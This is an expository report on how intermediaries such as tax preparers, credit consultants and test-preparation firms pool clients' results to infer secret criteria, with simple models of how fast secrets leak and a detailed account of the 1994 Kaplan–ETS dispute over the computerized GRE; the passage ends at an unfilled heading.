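# How intermediaries that pool feedback uncover hidden measurement criteria

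## What measurers hide, and what one result gives away

Tax agencies deciding which returns to examine, universities admitting students, lenders approving loans, and search engines ranking pages all apply criteria to large numbers of people or firms. Many keep part of their criteria secret, usually to prevent gaming: people who know the criteria may change what is measured without changing the quality the decision-maker cares about. But everyone who is measured gets some result, and businesses such as tax preparers, test-preparation companies, and credit consultants see the results of thousands of clients. By comparing those results, a business can sometimes work out a secret criterion that no client could have worked out alone.

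In this report, a *measurer* is whoever sets and applies a criterion. A *measured party* is a person, firm or AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) whose result depends on that criterion. The *hidden criterion* is whatever the measurer keeps secret to prevent gaming. *Feedback* is anything a measured party learns from being measured, such as a score, a pass or fail, an audit notice, or the questions on the test.

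### Why a measurer hides a criterion

Measurers can rarely observe what they want to know. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but that hasn't happened yet. A court wants to know whether a driver was impaired, but has to rely on the concentration of alcohol in his breath. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky 2018), a law-review article on how people game decisions and how decision-makers respond, calls the unobservable quality the "key characteristic" and its observable stand-ins proxies. Breath alcohol is a very close proxy for impairment, but many other proxies are much looser.

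Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) illustrate it with the number of books in a household. This number correlates closely with how well the children do at school, until a school uses it for admissions and parents fill the attic with unread books.

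Hardt and colleagues model this as a game. The measurer announces a rule, and the applicant may then change her features (the facts about her that the rule takes as input), but each change has a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to her and rejection −1, so if the rule would reject her, she will make any change that gets her accepted and costs less than 2. The rule therefore wrongly accepts unqualified applicants who can look qualified at a cost of less than 2. Books are cheap, so a rule based on books would let in many such applicants.

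In that game the applicant knows the rule. If she didn't, she couldn't tell whether to buy books, join a chess club or do neither, and she would waste some of what she spent. This argument for keeping the rule secret has some merit.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that governments and firms invoke gaming far too broadly to justify secrecy. In their view, gaming is harmful only when the proxy is just loosely tied to what the measurer wants to know, people can alter it without too much expense or effort, and the alteration leads to mistaken decisions. A borrower who starts paying on time after learning that late payments count against her has responded strategically to the rule, but she has also become a better borrower. Cofone and Strandburg add that measurers act strategically too. A measurer could often respond to the threat of gaming by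 building a better proxy, but secrecy may be cheaper. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose examining a decision-maker's pattern of errors, and how its decisions fall across groups, for signs that it uses opacity to cover bias, inefficiency or shirking.

Secrecy can also work against the measurer's own goals. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) uses a formal model to compare a firm that publishes its algorithm with one that hides it, and finds that publishing benefits the firm under a broad set of conditions. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) concludes that whether to hide test questions depends on the student. Hiding them spreads the incentive to study thinly over the whole syllabus, so a student who finds learning very hard may not study at all. In Lazear's model, announcing exactly what the test will require works better for such students.

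So many secret criteria probably don't need to be secret. A measurer does have reason to hide a criterion when it is a proxy that only loosely tracks what the measurer cares about and is easy to alter. Measured parties would also pay the most to know these criteria, so someone can make a business of uncovering them.

### Three kinds of secret

What measurers hide falls into three kinds, and they differ a lot in how much a measured party gets to see.

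**The content of a test.** A vocabulary test might sample fifty of the tens of thousands of words that a student could know. A student who has those fifty words in advance gets full marks but may know few others. Examinees get unusually rich feedback because the measurer has to show them the questions. They can remember some of these word for word, so they don't need statistics to infer them. An examinee still lacks the questions she has forgotten and those that only other examinees saw. What she remembers helps later examinees only if the test maker reuses questions, as the maker of the computerized GRE (an admissions exam for graduate schools) did.

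A measurer can hide **the rule or threshold that turns features into a result**, such as a lender's scoring formula or a search engine's ranking method. Even a measurer that favors openness may do this. Cofone and Strandburg cite the discussion site Reddit, which published its source code but withheld the "vote fuzzing" part so that spam programs couldn't use it to attack the site's ratings. A measured party sees only its own features and the result, and has to guess the rule that connects them. How well it can guess depends on the form of the result. An applicant who scores 640 one month and 655 the next, after paying off a card in between, learns more than an applicant who is refused twice.

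Sometimes the rules are public, but the measurer hides whom or when it will check. Drivers can look up the speed limit and taxpayers can read the tax code, but the police don't disclose where they will park patrol cars, and the tax agency doesn't disclose which returns it will audit. Legal scholars who defend some secrecy often cite examples of this kind, especially tax audits and the selection of air passengers for extra screening. People subject to these checks get little feedback. Most hear nothing, which for a taxpayer might mean that the return looked fine, that the agency had run out of auditors, or that it picks some returns at random. Even a taxpayer who is audited may not know which line of the return prompted the audit.

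A measurer can hide a rule in order to hide a choice. The US tax agency, for example, scores each return with a secret formula and uses the score to help decide whom to audit.

### Why use leaks

A measurer could keep a criterion perfectly secret by never applying it. Once it applies the criterion, it sends out results that depend on that criterion.

A measurer can't avoid giving away something about its criterion while the criterion still decides anything. If two versions of the criterion would give every party the same result, no party has any reason to care which is in force. Any two versions that a party would want to tell apart must therefore give somebody different results, and the result that party gets is evidence about which version is in force. The measurer can make results coarser, later or noisier, which reduces what each one gives away but can't eliminate it.

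Hardt and colleagues wrote briefly in their introduction that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because information about a classifier (a rule that sorts cases into classes, such as approve and deny) may leak and outsiders can often learn the rule from its results. Their own model, however, assumed a public rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the measurer keeps the rule secret. Applicants see examples of other people's features and results, perhaps from friends who applied to the same bank. They use these examples to estimate the rule, then adjust their own features to fit the estimate. Under standard assumptions from learning theory, the share of people on whom the estimate and the real rule disagree shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. Applicants can therefore learn the rule from the measurer's ordinary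 decisions, even if it makes no mistake that reveals the rule.

One example, though, reveals very little. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above a secret figure, and applicants know only that it lies between $20,000 and $80,000. The lender refuses an applicant who earns $45,000. She now knows the threshold is above $45,000, but that leaves a range of $35,000, and she may not get a second try for months. If the lender approves another applicant who earns $52,000, and the two of them talk, the range falls to $7,000.

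Real criteria are harder for a single applicant to work out than those in this toy example. A lender may use dozens of features, and a refusal doesn't show which of them was decisive. Cofone and Strandburg give this complexity as one reason gaming is harder than measurers claim. They are surely right about a person acting alone, but the argument is weaker for someone who has a few thousand results.

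### Inference is not theft

A hidden criterion can also be revealed through means other than results. A thief may copy an exam from a server the night before, an employee may pass the formula to a friend, or a court or statute may force the measurer to publish. In each case, all or much of the criterion comes out at once, and how long it stayed secret depended on security, employees' loyalty and the law.

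Feedback, by contrast, reveals the criteria in small pieces, through a channel that the measurer itself keeps open, and every piece goes to a party entitled to receive it. Tighter security therefore doesn't prevent the disclosure. Its extent depends on how many results the measurer releases, how much each one reveals and how many end up with the same party.

It isn't always clear whether information counts as feedback. That depends on how someone got the information, regardless of whether passing it on was lawful or decent. An examinee who memorizes questions and recites them to a coaching company may be breaking an agreement she signed before the test, but the questions count as feedback because she learned them by taking it. If she photographs a copy in the test maker's office, the questions don't count as feedback.

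### What an intermediary adds

An *intermediary* serves or connects many measured parties and sees their feedback. *Pooling* means combining that feedback to infer a hidden criterion. The typical intermediary is a firm with paying clients, but a web forum where applicants post their scores or a message board where AI agents leave notes for one another would also qualify. Ghalme and colleagues, who have credit scoring in mind, describe applicants as learning from information that media platforms or their own social networks gather.

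An intermediary has three advantages over a party on its own: it sees more results, it sees more varied ones, and it keeps records of them. The two loan applicants show why the number of results matters. Variety matters too, because a taxpayer sees only her own return, which looks much the same every year. A preparer with two thousand clients can look for pairs of returns that are nearly identical except for one deduction, where only one of the two was audited. One such pair could be chance, but twenty are harder to explain that way. Records let an intermediary use results from many years, so a coaching company can draw on every year's admissions test, while a student takes it only once or twice.

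An intermediary can also plan who tries what. Someone with one attempt will sensibly change everything that might help, so if she succeeds, she won't know which change worked. An intermediary can have one client change one thing and the next client another, and so learn the effect of each change separately. With a test, it can ask one examinee to remember the first ten questions and another the next ten. This can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed, because uncoordinated results overlap a good deal, and a tenth report of the same question adds nothing.

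Finally, it can use *probes*, attempts made to learn about the criterion rather than to get a good result. A probe makes no sense for someone who will be measured only once, because she would be stuck with a bad result and have no later attempt in which to use what she learned. A firm can use what it learns for many future clients, which can justify accepting a bad result. It may send an employee to sit the exam, or put up a website just to see how it ranks. Probes can also test cases that honest applicants rarely present, where a quirk in the rule could otherwise go unnoticed for years.

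Few intermediaries have all of these advantages. A forum collects results but can't easily tell its members what to try. A tax preparer can hardly file a provocative return in a client's name as a test without risking the loss of that client. The *life of the secret* is the time from a criterion's first use until measured parties know enough to game it. How much pooling shortens it depends on which of these advantages an intermediary has, and for some of them the gain can be calculated.

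### Pooling is not misconduct in itself

Intermediaries mostly provide ordinary help. Tax law is long, so people pay someone to read it for them. *Seeking professional Advice*, a conference abstract on US tax preparers, reports that about 60 percent of filers use a paid preparer and that the evidence on how preparers affect compliance is mixed. The effect is hard to establish because people choose whether to hire a preparer, and those who do may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their honesty.

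Pooled knowledge can also correct a measurer's mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a rule built on proxies will misjudge some people who deserve a good result, and that the decision becomes more accurate when those people learn what the rule responds to and adjust. Without pooling, people get that knowledge through their social connections. In experiments on a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that keeping the rule secret can disproportionately harm applicants with few connections, who have fewer examples to learn from. A consultant or a public forum can reduce that disadvantage.

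Intermediaries are hard to judge, and hard for a measurer to deal with, because they can use the same records to help clients honestly or to game the measure. A tax preparer who has watched a thousand audits knows which deductions the agency tends to question. He can use this to tell a client which receipts to keep or how large an invented deduction can safely be.

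## How pooling shortens the life of a secret

An intermediary with a hundred clients may learn a hidden criterion a hundred times as fast as a single client could, or only about seven times as fast. If the clients share only their conclusions, they may learn it no faster than they would alone. The speedup depends on what the measurer hides and on how much each new result adds to the earlier ones. Four small models show this with illustrative numbers that don't describe any real test, lender or tax agency.

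### Questions from a bank

Suppose a test maker keeps a bank of N questions and shows each examinee L of them, drawing them at random. A given question then has a chance of L/N of turning up in one sitting, and a chance of (1 − L/N)^n of staying out of n sittings in a row. If every examinee remembers all her questions and passes them to a coaching company, then after n sittings the company can expect to hold

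share of the bank known = 1 − (1 − L/N)^n

If the bank holds N = 400 questions and each sitting uses L = 30 of them, one sitting reveals 7.5% of the bank, ten reveal 54%, and 22 reveal 82%. Ten sittings reveal less than ten times as much as one (75%) because examinees increasingly report questions that the company already has. The 23rd examinee adds only about five new ones.

Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem. *The Careless Coupon Collector's Problem* (2026) describes the classical form, in which a collector receives one random coupon per round and wants a complete set. Here each sitting yields 30 questions, and collecting all 400 takes about 85 sittings on average. The company has little reason to go that far, since a client who has studied 82% of the bank will recognize about 25 of her 30 questions. Forgetting slows the company down more. If each examinee brings back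 ten questions instead of 30, L is in effect 10, and the company needs 68 sittings to reach 82%.

Real tests often don't draw at random. A computerized adaptive test chooses each question in light of the examinee's earlier answers, and unless its designers restrain it, it keeps choosing the questions that measure ability most precisely. Some questions then appear constantly and others never. Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, worked out how much this matters. They define a question's exposure rate as the share of all tests in which it appears. For a large number of tests, the average share of questions that two examinees have in common is

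overlap = r + S²/r

where r is the average exposure rate (always L/N) and S² is the variance of the exposure rates across the bank. Random selection makes the variance almost zero, so the overlap falls to its minimum, L/N. Any unevenness adds to it.

Chen and colleagues applied the formula to 7,000 simulated adaptive tests of 20 questions each, drawn from a bank of 360 mathematics questions. Random selection gave an overlap of 5.6%. Adaptive selection without restrictions gave an overlap of about 30% and left 61% of the bank unused. A method designed to limit each question to at most 20% of tests, combined with rules on the mix of topics, brought the overlap below 10%.

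A coaching company can benefit when some questions appear more often than others, even though it collects fewer distinct questions. If 40 popular questions in the bank of 400 each appear in half of all tests, and the other 360 share the remaining ten places, the company knows about 22% of the bank after five sittings, compared with 32% under random selection. But it knows 97% of the popular questions, which fill 20 of the next examinee's 30 places on average. She will recognize about 69% of her test, compared with 32% under random selection.

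A bank's size can therefore be a poor guide to its safety. In another simulation, Chen and colleagues found that doubling the bank from 360 to 720 questions cut the overlap only from 37% to 34% when nothing controlled exposure. Wainer (2000), in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law*, concluded that under the exposure controls of the time, a bank had to grow exponentially for its security to grow linearly, which no test maker could afford. A better measure is the number of leaked questions that the next examinee will see. Zhang and Chang (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*, used it to work out when several separate pools are safer than a single one. Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006), in *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, found that the damage was especially severe when thieves took the test early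 in a pool's use.

### A secret threshold

The lender in the previous section approved everyone whose income was above a secret figure between $20,000 and $80,000. Suppose an applicant may apply once a year and can choose what income to apply with. Her best first try is $50,000, the midpoint, because either answer halves the range. By repeating this for ten years, she narrows the range to 1/1,024 of its original width, or about $59.

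A credit consultant with k clients can spread them evenly over the range that could contain the lender's threshold, which cuts it into k + 1 equal parts. The lender refuses everyone below the threshold and approves everyone above it, so the consultant can see which part contains the threshold. The next year he spreads his clients over that part alone. After r years the range has shrunk by a factor of (k + 1)^r.

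| Clients | Years to reach 1/1,024 | Applications in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

With a hundred clients the consultant is about seven times as fast as one applicant, and with 1,023 he is only ten times as fast. Snir (1985), in *On Parallel Searching*, studied the same problem for computer processors searching a sorted list together. He showed that spreading the tries evenly is the best method in the worst case, and that p processors speed up the search only by a factor of log₂(p + 1).

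The return is so poor because applications sent on the same day can't take account of one another's results. The two that land closest to the threshold on either side settle the matter. The consultant sends the other 1,021 only because he can't know in advance which two those will be. When one applicant tries ten times in succession, she places each try where the earlier results have left the most doubt, and none is wasted. (The power of successive tries is also why theorists have looked for bounds on how many adaptive queries a held-out dataset can answer.)

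When the hidden criterion is a threshold, trying in parallel saves time but takes many more attempts. It is worthwhile only if the measurer limits how often each party can try. Someone who could apply every day could find the threshold in ten days without a consultant.

Planning between rounds matters as much as the number of clients. If the consultant with 31 clients a year takes whoever walks in, instead of choosing clients by income, their incomes will be scattered at random over the original $60,000 range. After two years he will still have 62 results, but most from the second year will only confirm what he already knew. On average, he will have narrowed the range to 1/32 of its original width, or $1,875, compared with $59 for the planned search.

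Snir adds that if the processors must pass each new range along one at a time, because no two can read it at once, their advantage over a single processor nearly disappears for long lists. This matters less for people whom a lender measures once a year, since they have months to share what they learn.

### When results are rare

An individual taxpayer has far fewer audits to learn from than a tax preparer does. If a tax agency audits 0.4% of returns, someone who files once a year is audited once every 250 years on average, while a preparer with 1,000 clients sees about four audits a year.

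That rate is close to the real one in the United States. According to Big Ideas for Small Business, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had examined 0.36% of individual returns for tax years 2015 through 2023 by the end of fiscal year 2025. The rate rises steeply with income. The IRS's *Compliance presence*, a chapter of its annual data book, gives 0.9% for people who reported $1 million to $5 million for 2021, and 6.6% for those who reported $10 million or more. At that rate, a preparer with 1,000 clients in the top group would see 66 audits for one year's returns. But audits of individuals have become less common. Counts in Taxgirl (2026), a tax website, add up to about 387,000 started in fiscal year 2024 and 307,000 in 2025.

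Seeing audits is only a start, since the preparer wants to know what prompts them. Suppose returns without a certain deduction face an audit rate of 0.4%, and returns with it face 2%. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of returns he needs of each kind:

returns per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none (5% significance), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). He needs about 720 returns in each group. He can expect roughly three audits among the returns without the deduction and 14 among those with it. If half of his 1,000 clients claim the deduction, he needs two filing seasons. If only 50 claim it, he needs about twelve years.

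This fivefold difference in risk is large. To tell 0.4% from 0.8%, he would need about 5,850 returns of each kind. He also doesn't know in advance which deduction to look at. If he checks a hundred that have no effect, a 5% standard will still flag about five of them. With a standard strict enough to prevent that, the number of returns of each kind he needs to detect the fivefold difference rises from 720 to about 1,720.

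Random IRS audits further slow a tax preparer who is trying to infer the audit criteria from his clients' results. He also has to wait years before he can count a return as unaudited, because a client who filed last spring and has heard nothing may still be audited. In the IRS data book for fiscal year 2025, the latest tax year outside the statute of limitations was 2021.

Because chance plays such a large part, a preparer has to repeat the same comparison many times, and many clients can do this side by side. Pooling can therefore help much more here than it did with the threshold. Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied a standard model of learning from noisy results. A player faces several slot-machine arms with different average payouts and tries to find the best one in as few pulls as possible. They asked how much faster k players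 get there together:

- If the players never communicate, they gain nothing. They also gain nothing if each works alone on the full problem and they then take a majority vote, because the vote is reliable only if each of them has already done enough pulls to solve the problem.
- If they may communicate once, at the end, they can be about √k times as fast, and no method does better in general. Each player explores a random part of the arms. About √k of them settle on the true best arm, and their agreement makes it stand out.
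- If they communicate repeatedly, dropping poor arms after each round and dividing the remaining work equally, they can be about k times as fast. They need only a modest number of rounds, which grows with the logarithm of the precision they want.

These results leave out logarithmic factors and hold for large problems. Still, they imply that a hundred clients gain roughly tenfold from a majority vote and a hundredfold from pooling their full records, with the same number of outcomes in both cases. A web forum whose members post only their own theories about what triggers an audit works much like the majority vote. A firm that keeps every client's return on file, including those that drew no audit, can come much closer to the full gain.

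### A thousand similar clients

All of this treats each client as independent evidence, but clients of the same preparer often resemble one another. They may live in the same town and work in the same trade, and he fills in their returns the same way. If something about his office attracts the agency's attention, it may audit several of them for a reason unrelated to the deduction he is studying.

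Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective number of clients = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of any two clients. If ρ is 0, n clients count as n independent ones, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. Even a small correlation greatly reduces the effective number of clients when the pool is large. With ρ = 0.05, 1,000 clients count as about 20 independent ones, and so do 10,000, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. At that point a preparer gains almost nothing from more clients of the same sort and would do better to exchange records with a preparer in another state.

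The correction can overstate the damage. An influence that raises the audit risk of all his clients equally distorts his estimate of the overall audit rate, but it largely cancels out when he compares clients who claim the deduction with those who don't. It does full damage when it affects one group more than the other, for instance if nearly everyone who claims the deduction works for the same employer.

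People who learn from friends face a similar limit. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models applicants who infer a hidden rule from peers who applied before them. The applicants belong to groups with different kinds and amounts of information, so some groups may improve more than others. A group of only salaried employees will learn little about how a lender treats the self-employed, however many of them share their results.

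An intermediary may also collect a biased sample of results. Suppose everyone who is audited posts about it on a forum, but only one in twenty of the others reports that nothing happened. A true audit rate of 0.4% will then look like 7.4%. Doubling the membership doesn't reduce the error, but it makes the wrong figure look better supported. Comparisons are also distorted if the people who claim a particular deduction are the most likely to post.

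### A formula for the life of a secret

The models combine into a simple estimate:

life of the secret = M / (nq)

A learner that needs M results to game a criterion, and pools them from n parties who each get q results per period, needs M/(nq) periods. For the bank of 400 questions, M is 22 sittings if learning 82% of the bank is enough. One examinee who sits once a year would need 22 years, but 264 such examinees who pool their results would need one month. For the deduction, M is 1,440 returns, half of each kind. An unaudited return counts as a result, so a preparer with 1,000 suitable clients needs about 1.4 years. If his clients count as only 20, he needs more than 70 years.

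M depends on the learner as well as the criterion. In the threshold example, a consultant who planned his clients' applications over two years needed 62 results to reach 1/1,024. One whose clients came with random incomes would need about 2,046 to get as close on average. Planning cuts M by a factor of 33, which shortens the life of the secret as much as having 33 times as many clients. A measurer that watches only how many clients the intermediaries have could miss the effect of a more capable learner, because M can fall while n and q stay the same.

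Even with pooling, uncovering a secret takes a minimum number of answers. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve a set of equally likely possibilities, so nobody can reliably pick one out of 1,024 with fewer than ten such answers. An audit result that comes up "no" 99.6% of the time provides, on average, only about one twenty-seventh as much information as an answer that halves the set, so the same task would take at least 266 returns.

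M also depends on how accurately someone has to know a criterion to game it, which can be more accurately than one might expect. People who game a rule usually change as little as they can, so they stop just past where they think the boundary is. If a consultant puts the lender's threshold at $50,000 when it is really $50,300, he is wrong about very few ordinary applicants, but every client he has coached up to $50,100 will be refused. Ghalme and colleagues show that, more generally, even if the estimated rule and the real one disagree about few people, the number whose results change can be large once everyone has adjusted to the estimate. A consultant can protect his clients by having them aim higher. In the lender's case that means $300 of extra income, but with a rule that combines dozens of features he may not know which way to err.

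### Where the formula fails

Dividing by n assumes that twice as many parties learn twice as fast. That is roughly right for noisy results that a firm pools in full, but wrong for the threshold, where M grows with the number of simultaneous tries, so doubling the clients from 31 to 62 would save at most a year. The formula also leaves out delay, such as the years a preparer must wait to be sure that a return has escaped audit. Three other problems with the formula are harder to fix.

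A learner usually has some prior knowledge. Lenders like round numbers, so a consultant might assume that the threshold is a multiple of $5,000. That leaves 13 candidates between $20,000 and $80,000, and he can find the right one in at most four successive tries. A former employee of the lender might need only one. Prior knowledge like this can reduce M below any minimum calculated by treating all possibilities as equally likely, but it can also be wrong. If the lender's threshold is $52,700, the consultant will settle confidently on a neighboring multiple and notice his mistake only when a result contradicts it.

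Measurers can add noise on purpose. If a lender reversed a random quarter of its decisions, its rule would take about four times as many results to learn, but a quarter of its decisions would go against its own judgment. Noise is hardest on applicants who have few results to average, but more openness doesn't always narrow the gap between groups. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) studies a model in which people see a noisy signal of a scoring rule and groups differ in how hard it is for them to change their features. Among people who weigh the signal against their prior beliefs, the gap in outcomes is often smallest when the rule is partly transparent. If a measurer can recognize probes and answer them falsely, collecting more of those answers only misleads, so no value of M is large enough.

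The criterion may change while the intermediary is still collecting results. If the time needed to uncover it, M/(nq), is 18 months and the measurer replaces the whole criterion every 12 months, the intermediary never finishes. Doubling its clients cuts the time to nine months, which leaves three months a year to use what it has learned. When the time needed is close to the replacement interval, a modest increase in clients or skill can therefore allow the intermediary to regularly uncover criteria that it previously never could.

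Partial changes are more common and harder to notice. The 2026 paper on the coupon collector studies a "careless" one, who loses coupons he has already collected, much as a coaching company loses a question when the test maker retires it. The company can see that the old question has stopped appearing, but a tax preparer may not notice that an audit risk has changed. If a deduction carried a 2% audit risk in the first year of his records and 0.4% in the second, his pooled figure will be about 1.2%, which matches neither year, and he may keep warning clients against a deduction that now carries much less risk.

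## Test preparation and the computerized GRE

In the second half of 1994, 22 employees of Kaplan, the world's largest test-preparation company, took the new computerized GRE and tried to memorize its questions. Kaplan compiled a list of about 200 questions and sent it to the test's maker, the Educational Testing Service (ETS). ETS thanked Kaplan, suspended the test for a week, and then sued. Because of the lawsuit, people on both sides testified under oath and internal documents became public. These records show in unusual detail how quickly Kaplan uncovered a hidden criterion and what ETS knew beforehand.

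### How an adaptive test picks its questions

In November 1993 ETS introduced an adaptive version of the GRE, the GRE-CAT, alongside the paper one. It starts everyone on a question of medium difficulty, then gives a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. The score depends on how many questions the examinee got right and how hard the questions were. Since examinees spend little time on questions far above or below their level, the test can be about half as long as the paper one.

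To choose questions, the program needs a model of how likely an examinee is to get each one right. Bungaro, Matteucci and colleagues (2026), in *A new method for cheating detection during computerized adaptive testing*, use a common one:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the examinee's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. The question's discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. The test maker estimates a and b before the question goes into use. Under this model, the information that one answer provides about ability is

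information = a² × P(1 − P)

A question provides the most information when P, the probability of a correct answer, is one half, which happens when the question's difficulty matches the examinee's ability. After each answer the program updates its estimate of that ability, θ, and in the simplest method it picks the unused question with the most information at that estimate. If two questions match her ability equally well but one has twice the discrimination, that one provides four times the information, so the program always picks it over the other. As a result, some questions turn up so often that examinees can memorize and share them, a danger that *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) describes. The opening questions are the easiest to predict, because the program starts with nothing to distinguish one examinee from another.

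ETS offered the paper GRE only a few times a year, with different questions each time, so remembered questions were of little use to later examinees. Overused questions mattered more on the computerized test, because ETS offered it almost every day and couldn't write a new test for each day. Stocking (1993), in *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm*, an ETS report from the year of the launch, noted that question pools were expensive to produce and that continual testing called for new ways to limit how often each question appeared.

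### What ETS knew before the launch

Other ETS staff had been blunter. *ETS and Test Cheating*, an article by FairTest, an advocacy group that has long criticized ETS, quotes documents from the lawsuit. A year before the launch, two ETS test developers wrote that they feared examinees would "remember questions and reveal them to their friends or to a coaching school". They also foresaw that members of a group might memorize different parts of the pool and combine them. Another test designer wrote that no amount of exposure control could rule this out.

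ETS used one pool of questions from November 1993 through September 1994, and a second one from October. Deseret News' *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994) reports that about 100,000 people took the GRE by computer in 1994, so the first pool may have served tens of thousands of them. When a New York State Senate committee asked about security in May 1994, ETS was using only the first pool, but it replied that it had chosen "to use many pools of questions simultaneously".

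### Twenty-two sittings

Motz (1997), the federal judge in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd.*, gives the fullest account of what Kaplan did. In August 1994 Jose Ferreira, who ran Kaplan's GRE courses, took the test himself and sent three employees to take it. They testified that he only wanted them to get a feel for it. Three more employees took it between October 28 and November 15. ETS had changed pools by then, so they didn't see the August questions, but the lists they brought back overlapped heavily with one another. Ferreira reported this to Jonathan Grayer, Kaplan's president, who told him to recruit people in other parts of the country. Fifteen more took the test in late November and early December.

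The four August sittings had drawn on the old pool, so the list of 200 questions then in use came from the other 18. Kaplan told ETS that it had 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). Kaplan had never seen the whole pool, so this must have been an estimate. If it was right, the pool held between 250 and 290 questions. The coverage formula for a question bank implies that, with random selection, 18 people could recover three quarters of such a pool if each remembered about 20 questions, which would take a good but not extraordinary memory.

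Kaplan could have done it with fewer people. Ferreira told the Los Angeles Times that he hadn't assigned anyone a particular part of the test, because he wanted to see what a few people could put together "just by talking to their friends". But the Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams* describes the people Kaplan used as expert test takers, and Kaplan sent them to nine cities. Experts answer most questions correctly, so an adaptive test soon shows them its hardest ones. Those questions can still help a weaker client, who would normally see easier ones. If she recognizes the first few questions and answers them correctly, the program will move her up to the hard ones that the experts saw.

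Kaplan had most of the October pool about ten weeks after it came into use. It had worked on the pool for about six weeks, with most of the sittings at the end. Nobody knows whether other people had done the same with the first pool, which was in use for 11 months. ETS said in December 1994 that it had no evidence of cheating.

### Would a repeat taker know half the test?

In her deposition, ETS president Nancy Cole called the overlap among the Kaplan employees' tests high, though neither side published a figure. She also conceded that in November 1994 "one or two good memorizers" could have given a later examinee a substantial advantage.

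Melissa Mack, a Kaplan spokeswoman, told The Daily Pennsylvanian, a student newspaper, that someone who took the GRE twice in six months "would know 50 percent of the questions". Kevin Gonzalez of ETS replied that the question pools were so large that there was "no chance" students could have cheated by memorizing earlier questions.

Gonzalez's reply is hard to reconcile with Cole's testimony. Whether Mack's 50% figure is realistic depends on the test dates. Someone who took the test in August and again in November would have faced two different pools and might have recognized nothing. Within one pool, 50% isn't far-fetched. The simulations by Chen and colleagues without exposure limits gave an overlap of about 30% to 37%, averaged over pairs of test takers with different abilities. A repeat taker's ability has probably changed little, so the program will tend to give her the same questions.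 But she may not know the answers to questions she has seen before, and ETS did have some exposure controls. Mack probably presented a worst case as typical.

### The suspension and the lawsuit

ETS received Kaplan's list on December 10, 1994, and the two organizations met two days later. Grayer wanted ETS to stop giving the computerized test immediately. In a later conversation, Cole allegedly told him that the questions on Kaplan's list were old. Kaplan sent two more employees to take the test, and they saw the same questions. Kaplan needed only two sittings to check that ETS hadn't replaced the pool, compared with 18 to recover it.

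On December 15 ETS announced that it would suspend the test for the last week of the month. It offered the test in only three weeks of January and in two or three weeks of each month from February through August. It also began to rotate question pools, wrote new ones faster, and studied how easily people could memorize questions and how much they gained from knowing them in advance. It had planned to drop the paper GRE in 1997 but postponed this until 1999. Gonzalez said the delay was for flexibility, while Mack credited Kaplan's research. Education Week (1999) reported that the GRE was available only on computer by 1999.

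ETS sued within weeks of the meeting, for copyright infringement, breach of contract, fraud and violation of a federal law on stored electronic communications.

Kaplan said in its defense that it had tested the exam's security and reported what it found to ETS, the only party that could fix it. Motz found no evidence that Kaplan had used any of the questions in its teaching, and ETS improved its security afterwards. Mack argued that Kaplan had an interest in a secure test, because nobody would pay for a course if cheating worked better.

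ETS saw Kaplan's actions as copying for commercial gain. "They stole questions from us," Gonzalez said. Cole pointed out that coaching firms had reason to dislike computerized tests. A firm can prepare a large class for a fixed date, but tests offered on almost any day require more classes and equipment. Motz said a jury might find a more specific motive. Ferreira had worried for over a year that Kaplan was behind in preparing students for adaptive tests, and discrediting the GRE-CAT would have given the company time to catch up.

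Motz wrote that if Kaplan had simply told ETS about the problem, "no reasonable person would conclude that it had acted wrongfully". But Kaplan had also hired a public relations firm, written to the deans of about 80 colleges and universities, and advertised its research skills. Its executives had told reporters there was no organized plan and that any student could have done the same. Motz thought a jury could read this as an attempt to exaggerate how easy the breach had been. He therefore left it to a trial to decide whether the copying was "fair use", the exception in copyright law for purposes such as criticism and research.

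Motz dismissed the other claims. Examinees had to sign a confidentiality statement, but ETS showed it to them on the day of the test, when it was too late for a refund, and he doubted that it was binding. He didn't have to decide, because ETS had asked for no damages under the contract and fraud claims. He held that the law on stored communications covers people who gain access to information they aren't entitled to see. Kaplan's employees were entitled to see the questions, whatever they did with them later.

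Kaplan and ETS settled before trial. Viadero (1998) reported in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* that Kaplan agreed in January 1998 to pay ETS $150,000 and not to memorize and reproduce its questions again. Kaplan didn't admit to breaking the law, but it accepted that some of its actions were inappropriate and had harmed ETS. It also said it had never had evidence that any student cheated. The courts therefore never decided whether an intermediary may copy a secret test to show that its secrecy is weak.

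### Recalled questions on the web

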